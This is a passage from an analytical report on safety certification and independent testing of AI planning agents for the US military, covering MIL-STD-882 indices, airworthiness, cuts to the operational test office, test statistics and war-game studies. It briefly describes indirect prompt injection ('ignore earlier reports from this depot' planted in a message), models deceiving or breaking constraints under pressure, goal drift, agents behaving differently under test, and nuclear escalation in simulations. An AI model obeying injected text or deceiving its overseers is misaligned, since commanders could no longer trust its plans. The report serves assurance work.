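At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. At index 5, safety engineers need do nothing more once they have agreed that the software has no bearing on safety. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) gives guidance on carrying out these tasks.

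A programme that skips some of the work can still field the software, but it must record the gap as a risk, rated High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

### The same planner, rated twice

Suppose the force-allocation agent proposes moving an engineer battalion over a weak bridge. People could die, so the severity is Catastrophic.

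In the first case, the agent only drafts the move, and a staff officer decides whether to write the order. If the officer does nothing, the battalion doesn't move and nobody gets hurt. That makes the agent Influential, with an index of 3.

In the second case the agent sends the order itself and the drivers set off. If nobody has a planned way to catch a bad order, the agent is Autonomous, with an index of 1. If the headquarters held each order for 30 minutes while an independent program checked the route, the agent would be Semi-autonomous, but the index for a Catastrophic hazard would still be 1.

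| | Agent drafts, officer decides | Agent sends the order |
|---|---|---|
| Control category | Influential | Autonomous or Semi-autonomous |
| Criticality index | 3 | 1 |
| Required analysis | Requirements and architecture | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Required testing | In-depth safety testing | In-depth safety testing |
| Risk recorded if the work is incomplete | Medium | High |
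| Who can accept that risk | Programme manager | Component acquisition executive |

The planner is identical in both columns, including its model, its memory and its tendency to rely on an old report about a bridge.

Engineers could argue that the second rating is too strict, because the categories describe software that controls hardware, whereas this agent gives orders to people, and a driver may well stop at a bridge that looks unsafe. They could also argue that the first rating is too lenient. The Influential category covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard defines elsewhere as relating to Marginal or Negligible accidents. A strict engineer could therefore say that advice belongs in category 3 when lives depend on it, which raises the index to 2 and requires independent backups.

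It makes sense to rate software by its role, since a wrong answer does more harm if nobody checks it before it takes effect. But this gives the buyer a reason to call an agent advisory, because that label saves a good deal of work and lets a more junior official sign. The label may also stop being true. If tired officers start copying the agent's proposals straight into orders, the agent has in practice moved towards the second column, even though its software hasn't changed. The standard requires programmes to look for new hazards when users, interfaces or missions change, so a careful programme office would rate the agent again, provided it noticed how officers were using it.

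The extra work at index 1 is also very hard to complete for a language model. Engineers can review the ordinary code around the model, such as the control loop and the database queries, but they can't review the model in the same way. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no line of code sets out how it should treat a weak bridge. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but not nearly well enough to replace a code review. The programme would therefore have to record the analysis as incomplete and the risk as High. More money would not fix this, so the agent could be fielded only if the acquisition executive was willing to sign for that risk.

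Independent checks can partly solve this problem. An appendix to the standard gives example criteria for rating a software defect by how many independent safeguards remain between it and a Catastrophic or Critical accident. The risk is High with no safeguards, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. If testers find that the drafting agent uses month-old bridge ratings, and the staff officer is the only safeguard, the risk is Serious. Adding the route-checking program lowers it to Medium, and engineers can analyse every line of that program. The criteria treat a human action as equal to an automatic interlock, which seems generous if the officer sees only the agent's own summary of the route.

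### Airworthiness

Airworthiness certification is the strictest military version of this approach. Before an aircraft may fly, an engineering authority must find that its particular configuration is safe within stated limits, such as those on speed, altitude and load. The Air Force issues type certificates for designs and flight releases for particular configurations, and a flight release can carry tight restrictions. The Navy issues flight clearances, and the Army issues airworthiness releases. Each approval covers the aircraft as the engineers examined it, and they must review any significant change.

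The airworthiness criteria are in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, and the Department of War published edition D on 29 May 2026. Each criterion now consists of a standard and a method of compliance, according to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (lesliehenry1, 2026), a post on an aerospace company's website. The method separates the checks engineers must finish before flight testing from those that can wait. This is useful for learned software because engineers can approve a restricted test flight before they know enough to approve general use.

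DO-178C is the civil aviation standard for software, and military programmes also use it. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) showed that a machine-learning component could meet the objectives for level D, the second lowest, despite "major incompatibilities" with traditional development. Level D software has to meet only a limited subset of the standard's objectives, so the result doesn't extend to software whose failure could kill a crew.

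Army aviation has had trouble turning general policy into working rules. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar for defence engineers, said the policies lacked detailed guidance and warned that the Army was losing the institutional knowledge it needed to modernise.

### Aircraft that learned software has flown

The Air Force has nonetheless let learned software fly a fighter. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can control it. In December 2022 AI agents began flying it in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In September 2023 they flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and that the two aircraft had come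 within 2,000 feet of each other.

The case for flying rested mainly on the safety pilots and the limits set on the software, so the engineers did not have to prove that the agents would always fly well. The pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch the agent off at any time. The aircraft's own systems could also disconnect the experimental software if it broke those limits, returning the pilots to the normal F-16 controls. DARPA said that the safety pilots never had to switch the agents off in the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are too few to show that a failure is rarer than one in a thousand.

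Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's drones for flying alongside crewed fighters, have no pilot on board to take over. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Their design separates the software that keeps the aircraft flying from the mission autonomy software, which chooses manoeuvres and tactics. Collins Aerospace supplies the mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI supplies it for the YFQ-44A. Both connect through a government-owned interface.

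This separation should make airworthiness easier to certify. If the flight-control software refuses any command that would overstress the wings or break an altitude limit, engineers can concentrate their strictest checks on that software, and the service can replace the mission software without repeating the whole certification. The separation doesn't show that the tactics are good, since an airworthy aircraft can still fly towards the wrong target. Weapons raise separate questions under Directive 3000.09. The Air Force has published little about the evidence it uses to approve the mission software.

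### Why a staff planner can't follow the same route

Both aircraft have a physical envelope, the range of speeds, heights, loads and distances within which they can fly safely. Sensors measure these quantities many times a second, so a simple program can detect when the aircraft is near a limit without analysing why the agent is heading there. There is also usually a safe response, such as levelling the wings and climbing, or giving the controls to a pilot.

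A staff planner has no comparable instrument to measure how close a campaign plan is to disaster, and the harm from a bad allocation may appear three days later, when a brigade runs short of shells. A headquarters also cannot always make a failing planner safe by stopping it, because units that wait for orders still use fuel and may still be under fire.

Developers can still set hard limits on parts of the agent's work. Ordinary software can check that a bridge will carry a vehicle, that a convoy has enough fuel to arrive, and that the agent has permission to task a particular unit. An assurance case could use those checks to support some narrow claims, but a plan can pass all of them and still send military engineers to the wrong brigade.

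## Who runs the tests, and how independent are they?

The company that built an agent knows it best, but also profits from a good test result. Congress set up an independent test office inside the Pentagon in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services were testing their weapons properly. In 2025 the Pentagon cut that office by about half.

Two kinds of test matter for planning software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes developmental testing as feedback on a system's design, and operational testing as a check that the system works in realistic conditions. A developmental test of the force-allocation agent might feed it last year's readiness reports and compare its proposals with what planners did. In an operational test, a tired headquarters staff would use it in the middle of an exercise.

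### The bodies that produce evidence

Contractors run the first developmental tests. The programme office, which manages the purchase, may have its own testers or may only review the contractor's data. Its manager has to deliver on time and within budget, so a bad result is unwelcome to the office as well as the contractor. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on programmes to pay for new test tools, and that some programmes can't afford them.

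Each military department has an agency for operational testing: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. They report to their service's leadership, so they are independent of the programme office but not of a service that badly wants the system. No single service's agency is the obvious tester for a theatre headquarters agent such as Thunderforge, which the Defense Innovation Unit bought for two joint commands.

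The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the Pentagon's frameworks for testing AI and leads Agent Network. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, who sets the policy for developmental testing. One under secretary therefore oversees both the project and the rules for its early tests. Testers would have to report a disappointing result up the same chain of command that promised the system, though this doesn't mean that the tests will be poor.

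The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI models, largely under voluntary agreements with the companies that train them. Its staff have no stake in a military programme, but a model evaluation covers only part of an agent and not the headquarters that uses it.

| Body | Whom it answers to | Can it stop a system? |
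|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Its owners and its customer | It can decline to sell or deliver |
| Programme office | Senior acquisition officials | It can reject or delay a delivery, unless a superior overrules it |
| Service operational test agency | The leadership of its service | No, it reports what it found |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The defense secretary, with reports to Congress | Only indirectly, by refusing to approve a test plan |
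| Chief Digital and AI Office | The under secretary for research and engineering | It can hold back its own projects |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | No |

### What protects the Director

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the independent office. The Director's staff mostly oversee tests that the services carry out, reviewing the plans, watching the tests and judging the results.

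The Director's independence comes from section 139 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. Under the official text on govinfo, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, "without regard to political affiliation", and can remove the Director but must give Congress the reasons. The Director can take concerns directly to the defense secretary without anyone's approval, and the Director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The law also bars the Director from running developmental tests, so the office doesn't judge its own work.

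These provisions protect the Director's opinion but don't give the Director a veto over fielding. The Director must approve the operational test plan for each major programme. A separate law, whose history Counsel Stack records, has long barred major programmes from going beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until they finish initial operational testing. But the department can decide to use a system before the Director has reported on it. The Director must then send the report "as soon as practicable", according to the federal law text reproduced on CustomsMobile.

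A limit on production also does little to slow the spread of software. An administrator can give an agent to every headquarters in an afternoon, without the factory a missile maker needs to go from ten missiles to a thousand.

The Director's remit otherwise fits planning agents better than the directive on autonomous weapons does. The law defines operational testing as the field test of "weapons, equipment, or munitions", and a planning agent could reasonably count as equipment. The Director can also designate a programme as major, which brings it under the stricter rules whatever it costs. So the Director could probably claim oversight of Agent Network.

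### The 2025 cut

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. The order cut the total by about half and the number of civilians by nearly two thirds. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

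Other counts of the office's civilian posts start from a higher figure. The table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO's review of the reorganisation, adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) draws on the same review but gives 126 posts before the cut, of which 106 were filled. The table may leave out directorates that the office abolished, which would explain the difference. On any of these counts, the office lost most of its civilian posts and has since regained some.

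Hegseth said in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. The cut also fits the view of risk he gave in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Soldiers waiting for equipment are also at risk, and some may die if a test delays a good system by two years. But testing also catches bad systems, which nobody can identify in advance.

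Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". Schmidt and Guertin, who are former directors of the office and so not neutral about it, argue that it needs more capacity now, because developers can change software overnight and each update can break something that worked before. They report that Pentagon leaders expect a leaner workforce to force innovation, including automated testing, but they say most of the tools for automating realistic tests are still prototypes. They give the persuasive example of the simulator for the F-35 fighter, which became a trusted test tool only after the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft. By then, the faults that testers found cost more to fix.

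Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, connected the cut to the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. She said the department awarded the contracts faster than a proper assessment normally takes, and that the models would probably not meet the usual standard for critical military support. Those models are now out of date. She also argued that someone independent should check a company's claims before a military relies on them, and that argument still applies.

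GAO's review supports critics who say the office lacks capacity. Officers who assess individual programmes told GAO they had taken on more of them, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in 2024, partly because some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Military Times adds that the office covers only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff fear the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

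For AI agents, where the cuts fell matters as much as their size. The office abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, but rebuilt its cyber assessment programme from five posts to nine, out of an original ten. It can probably now test whether an enemy can hack a planning agent better than it can test whether the agent plans well. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and did not identify any fielded weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed.

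### How Congress responded

The defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Hegseth, who ordered the cut, therefore judges how much is enough. The act also protects seven test programmes until 30 September 2027, including the one for cyber assessments, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. To shrink one of them, the secretary must send Congress a plan and wait 30 days. Another section bars the secretary from eliminating certain "red teams", testers who play the attacker, without a formal certification to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

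Congress also requires the Director to assess three named efforts in the annual report. One is the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data between the services. If the department buys it through the software pathway, the Director must use an alternative test process that the act created for software. If Congress wanted an independent opinion on Agent Network, it could add that program to the named efforts in a later act.

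The department has been slow to answer questions. Congress wanted a report on the effects of the cut within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but it had not arrived by May 2026. In August, members of both armed services committees complained that the testing office's annual reports had disappeared from its website. They noted that the law requires an unclassified version (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). These reports are one of the few ways for outsiders to learn that a weapon did badly in tests. The Director's deputies also lost their senior rank, which was close to that of a two-star general, in the reorganisation. The House's bill for the 2027 authorisation act has a section on these posts, according to the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor.

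### What the official guidance asks for

The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Testing and Evaluation* page lists four frameworks, which cover AI models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. Applied to the force-allocation agent, they would prompt testers to ask:

- whether the model reads a readiness report correctly
- whether the agent queries the right database and copes when it is offline
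- whether staff officers notice a bad proposal
- whether the headquarters allocates forces better with the agent than without it

The page also asks programmes whether they monitor performance continuously and whether they have clear signs for when to retire a system.

These are sensible questions, but the frameworks' stated purpose is to set out "what to consider" in a test strategy. GAO distinguishes policy, which requires people to act, from guidance, which is generally optional. A programme manager could therefore choose not to adopt any of the four frameworks.

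Operational testing has firmer rules. DoD Instruction 5000.98 covers systems bought through both the normal acquisition system and non-standard routes, so buying an agent as a prototype doesn't by itself exempt it. Under the instruction, testers should also help write the acquisition strategy. A companion manual, DoDM 5000.101, specifically covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon issued both in December 2024, five months before it cut the office responsible for them.

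### Testers arrive late

GAO's December 2025 report compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of successful companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed digital models of the product, and continually asking users for feedback. GAO found that the policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but that those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO also examined the plans of eight programmes and found no evidence that any of them had applied the practices.

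Involving testers early matters a lot for an agent because the contract determines what they can see. To find out why an agent ignored a repair depot, for example, testers need its trajectories, the records of the steps it took. If nobody asked for those records before the company signed, the testers may get only the final proposals. The policies leave a similar gap for ordinary weapons, since they don't say whether testers get access to the contractor's digital models.

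Slow reporting is another problem. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until someone had signed the report. An agent's model may change every few months, so by the time testers share a finding, it could describe a version that the headquarters no longer uses.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. GAO's criticism partly supports officials who find the current system slow, but GAO recommends bringing testers in sooner. In his acquisition memorandum of November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. GAO had finished its analysis by then and did not assess those changes.

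### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common system for testing AI. The project, called Mystic Depot, has two parts. One is an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to an AI system, tests it and records the results. The other is a set of benchmarks, the tests that the harness runs, which must cover unclassified, secret and top secret work and be hard to game, according to ExecutiveGov.

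The harness has to accept any company's AI without favouring a vendor or a type of design. It must audit agents safely, attack them automatically with hostile instructions, and run repeatable simulations of a failing network. The defence journalist Michael Peck reported that it must also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together.

With a harness like this, testers could give the same theatre to three groups: a planning staff, the force-allocation agent, and a staff using the agent. They could cut the link to the fuel database for six hours on the second day, plant a false report about a bridge, and count the units that ran short by the fourth day. If the staff with the agent did worse than the staff alone, the agent's high score when working alone would be of little use to a commander. Vendors rarely publish this comparison, though a buyer would learn more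 from it than from another claim about hours saved.

The request, which had a 24 March deadline for proposals, also asks companies to break complex abilities into smaller, measurable tasks. This makes scoring easier but could miss errors that build up over a long plan. A shared harness wouldn't by itself make the tests independent. A programme office that chose the scenarios and kept the results could still pick an easy theatre. Both accounts describe what the government asked for, so they are not evidence that a harness can do all this.

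### A duty to assess AI

Congress has given the department a broader duty to assess AI. Section 1533 of the December 2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires the department to set up the cross-functional team on AI models by 1 June 2026. The team must finish its assessment framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. The framework must include a procedure for using other agencies' assessments, which would let the department rely on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

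The Chief Digital and AI Officer leads the team, so the official in charge of Agent Network will also lead the work on the standard for judging it. The act lists the offices that must be represented on the team, including the under secretary for research and engineering and the services' acquisition chiefs. It doesn't list the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, although the secretary can add other offices.

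The definition of a major system can exclude important planning agents. A major system must support the department's work, be part of an important information system, and have at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold, but a force-allocation agent used by 200 planners in one headquarters would not, even if its proposals moved half the trucks in Europe. The number of users is a poor measure for software that advises a commander, though it is reasonable for an office tool.

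The 2025 act requires the secretary to brief Congress within 30 days of finishing the assessments. Section 1533 has no provision for what should happen to a system that does badly. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act has sections on reporting AI incidents and on deploying AI models rapidly.

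## Why do standard tests say less about an agent that plans?

Even a well-staffed independent test office would find a planning agent hard to assess. Testers can't try every situation that equipment will meet, so they test a sample and argue that it represents the rest. For a truck, they might sort loads into light, medium and full, try one from each group, and do extra runs near the weight limit. This works because a truck that climbs a hill with eight tonnes will almost certainly climb it with seven. A planning agent's behaviour in one situation is a much weaker guide to its behaviour in similar ones, so the same amount of testing reveals less about how it will behave in use.

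Richard and colleagues tried to work out exactly where the standard methods go wrong. They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and compared the answers with seven properties of AI agents:

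- memory that lasts between sessions and operators
- priorities that shift with the situation, without an explicit instruction
- a set of tools and databases that can grow after approval
- actions that nobody can list in full at the design stage
- the agent's own choice of which sources to query
- variation that builds up from step to step
- delegation to other agents, often in plain language

They found eight assumptions that these properties weaken. Seven are about the system, and the eighth is that a human operator can supervise it.

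Richard and colleagues give good reasons to expect standard tests to mislead, but they do not estimate how often this happens. They inferred the problems from descriptions of test methods and agents, and did not put an agent through a military test. They also interviewed about a dozen experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, but found them through personal contacts. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and published frameworks leave out much of what experienced testers do.

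### Describing the agent in advance

Testers usually assume that they can sort a system's possible behaviour into classes and test one case from each class to represent the rest. Richard and colleagues imagine a force-allocation agent that proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens (watches and protects) the main effort, the force with the most important task, an hour before that force is committed. Because both proposals reassign a unit, a tester would put them in the same class and might check only the maintenance move. The agent would pass the test, even though its other proposal would leave the main effort without its screen when it was most vulnerable.

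The tester could add a separate class for screening units, but that would catch only this mistake. Whether a move is dangerous depends on the time, the enemy and the rest of the plan, and nobody can write down every combination beforehand. Scoring only the final recommendation can also miss a failure, because an agent that invents a fuel figure may still recommend a sensible move if the figure happens to be roughly right. Checking the whole trajectory would catch the invented figure, but the number of possible trajectories grows rapidly with the length of the task.

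Test plans also list the inputs a system will receive, whereas a planning agent chooses many of its own inputs while it runs. Suppose testers remove the feed of fuel data in half of their trials. In those trials the agent might turn to an old spreadsheet. If its plans get worse, the testers can't easily tell whether the missing feed or the old spreadsheet was the cause. The agent may also treat text it reads as an instruction. An enemy might change the plan by slipping a sentence such as "ignore earlier reports from this depot" into a readiness message, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A check on the message's format and length would let it through.

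Integration tests, which check how a system works with others, assume a fixed set of connections, but an agent can gain new ones after approval. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, several countries' agents share information through a central coalition agent, and then another country's system joins with its own rules of engagement and classification rules. Engineers would see this as a new connection, but it also changes who exchanges information with whom and what each country is responsible for, and it makes the approved list of connections out of date.

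More connections also mean many more combinations to test. If an agent uses 12 sources and any of them may be offline, there are 4,096 combinations. Adding three sources raises that to 32,768. Testers normally save effort by covering every pair or set of three, which relies on the assumption that most faults come from interactions between a few factors. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents.

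### An agent that changes between tests

Standard statistical methods treat repeated trials under the same conditions as independent draws from a stable process. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, even with settings that users expect to prevent this. In an agent, this variation builds up over many steps, so two staffs who give the same planning agent the same problem may get different options, and get them at different times, even if neither staff makes an error.

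Testers can measure this variation by repeating each scenario many times. They need to look at the success rate in each scenario as well as the average, because two agents with the same average may need quite different restrictions. With an average of 90 per cent over ten scenarios, one agent might fail one run in ten in every scenario, while another might fail every run in one scenario and none in the others.

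Programmes also assume that test evidence stays current until someone declares a change, such as a new software version. But an agent that keeps memories can start behaving differently without any declared change. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. When one watch officer hands over to the next, the agent passes on its own past guesses along with the sightings, without marking which is which. Those guesses influence what it does next, but they did not exist when the testers examined it. The version number hasn't changed, so nobody orders a retest. Freezing the memory would keep the test evidence current, but the agent would lose the continuity that made it useful.

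Testers also need a stable objective to judge behaviour against. A long-horizon agent breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold. It might give fuel priority over engineers because new intelligence justifies the switch, or because it has misread what the commander wants. The recommendation could look the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents drifted from their assigned goals during long tasks. They also cite a benchmark in which many advanced models broke constraints or deceived under pressure, and newer generations did not reliably do better. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal drift, but none is an accepted standard.

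### When several agents work together

Engineers normally test the parts of a system before testing the whole. They assume that a part's test results remain reliable after installation, so later tests can concentrate on how the parts interact. Ordinary components exchange data through an interface that engineers specified in advance, but one agent often passes another text that it has just written, so the second agent may receive inputs that no tester gave it.

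Richard and colleagues give the example of a planning agent that assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each subagent can return a sound plan, but the combined plan can still fail. The supply plan might have a brigade crossing a river on Tuesday, while the strike plan has it crossing on Thursday. Staff officers would have a good chance of spotting this when they compared notes, but the agent has replaced those conversations. Agents may also restate each other's guesses as facts, so that "the depot is probably open" becomes "the depot is open" in the next agent's summary.

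Some experimental evidence suggests that models that are safe individually can be unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time. Attacking either model alone worked less than 3 per cent of the time. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict what would happen in a headquarters. But the result does mean that a buyer can't add up the safety scores of individual models to get a score for the system.

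Testers should test the complete assembly, but the effects they want to measure may be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. According to a 2026 study by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy that Richard and colleagues cite, this was true of the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Even if all seven assumptions held, showing that an agent rarely fails would take many test runs. Suppose testers run the agent *n* times, the runs are independent, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Testers therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent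 confidence that an agent fails no more than once in 1,000 runs.

The table compares this with the probability levels in MIL-STD-882. The standard doesn't rely on failure probabilities for software, so the last two columns only give a sense of scale.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Matching probability level | Risk if the mishap is Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 per cent | Probable | High |
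| 300 | 1 per cent | Occasional | High |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium |

After 200 runs without a failure, the force-allocation agent could still fail more than once in every 100 runs. A single failure during testing raises the number of runs needed to support the same bound of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700.

Simulation makes 3,000 runs feasible. If each run takes two hours, 20 simulators working around the clock would finish in less than a fortnight. With a real headquarters staff, 3,000 three-day exercises held one after another would take almost 25 years. The supplier would have replaced the model many times by then, and testers could not simply add the old model's clean runs to the new one's.

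Testing steps individually doesn't reduce the number of steps testers must run, because errors compound and each step must be much more reliable than the whole plan. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a 100-step plan has only about a 37 per cent chance of success. For 999 out of 1,000 such plans to succeed, each step can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. By the same 3/*n* rule, testers would need 300,000 steps without a failure to show this, exactly as many as there are in 3,000 full runs. Single steps are cheaper to test, but they may fail more often inside a long plan. The calculation also assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs an error.

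### What memory does to the sample

The 3/*n* rule works only if the runs are independent, and an agent with memory can easily break that condition. Suppose the agent stores a note during its first test run that a certain bridge can carry 70 tonnes, then uses that note in the next 99 runs. If the note is right, all 100 runs may succeed, but the testers will have checked only one note about the bridge.

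Statisticians have a standard correction for grouped results like these. If each group contains *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then *n* runs are worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Imagine 3,000 clean runs that come from 30 simulated campaigns of 100 runs each, with the agent keeping its memory throughout each campaign:

| Correlation within a campaign | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate upper bound on failure rate |
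|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1 per cent |
| 1 | 30 | 10 per cent |

Even a modest correlation makes the bound about ten times worse. Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because if every run succeeds there is no variation to compare. They would have to assume a value or get one from tests in which the agent sometimes fails.

Wiping the memory before each run would remove this source of dependence, but testers would then be testing an agent with no history, while the headquarters uses one that has been collecting notes for months. A better method would be to build up many separate memories in different simulated campaigns and test the agent with each of them. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, this would take about 3,000 campaigns, far more work than 3,000 short runs.

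The bound applies only to situations like those the testers chose, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed. The result would be even less reliable if the agent behaved differently when it recognised a test.

### War games with language models

The closest published tests of military planning by language models are simulated crises and war games. They are much smaller than the calculations above would require, and most were designed to study how models behave rather than to decide whether to approve a product.

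In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight agents each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. All eight agents in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers tested five models. On each turn, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

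All five models escalated in some form, and the escalation was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Most escalated even in the neutral scenario. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably affected the results, and they don't treat the results as a strong indication of how such agents would act in general. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also very old now.

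In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

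At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The closest they came to conceding was to return to the starting position.

For testers, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 tactical nuclear use and 1,000 full nuclear war. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline.

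A tester who had tried only the open-ended scenarios would have called GPT-5.2 restrained, perhaps too restrained. Sorting scenarios into classes can mislead in this way, because the tester would first have to suspect that a deadline mattered. However, Payne couldn't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story, because each scenario was written either with a deadline or without one.

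### How much do the war games prove?

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that never made concessions may therefore have been playing sensibly. It could still make dangerous recommendations in a real crisis, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it refused to concede because of bad judgement or because it understood the rules well.

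The game also included random accidents. Once a side took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Three games reached full nuclear war, and accidents caused two of them, as Payne openly acknowledges. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. A critique on the LessWrong forum, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents over the 21 games. It objects that the accidents only ever made things worse, and that some of the study's totals include them as if the models had chosen them. This is a fair objection to the figures for full nuclear war, but accidents seem unlikely to explain all of the difference between GPT-5.2's two sets of games.

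Payne's games also had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare human experts with simulated players, in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. A comparison with people is valuable to a buyer because the alternative to an agent is usually a human staff, which also makes mistakes.

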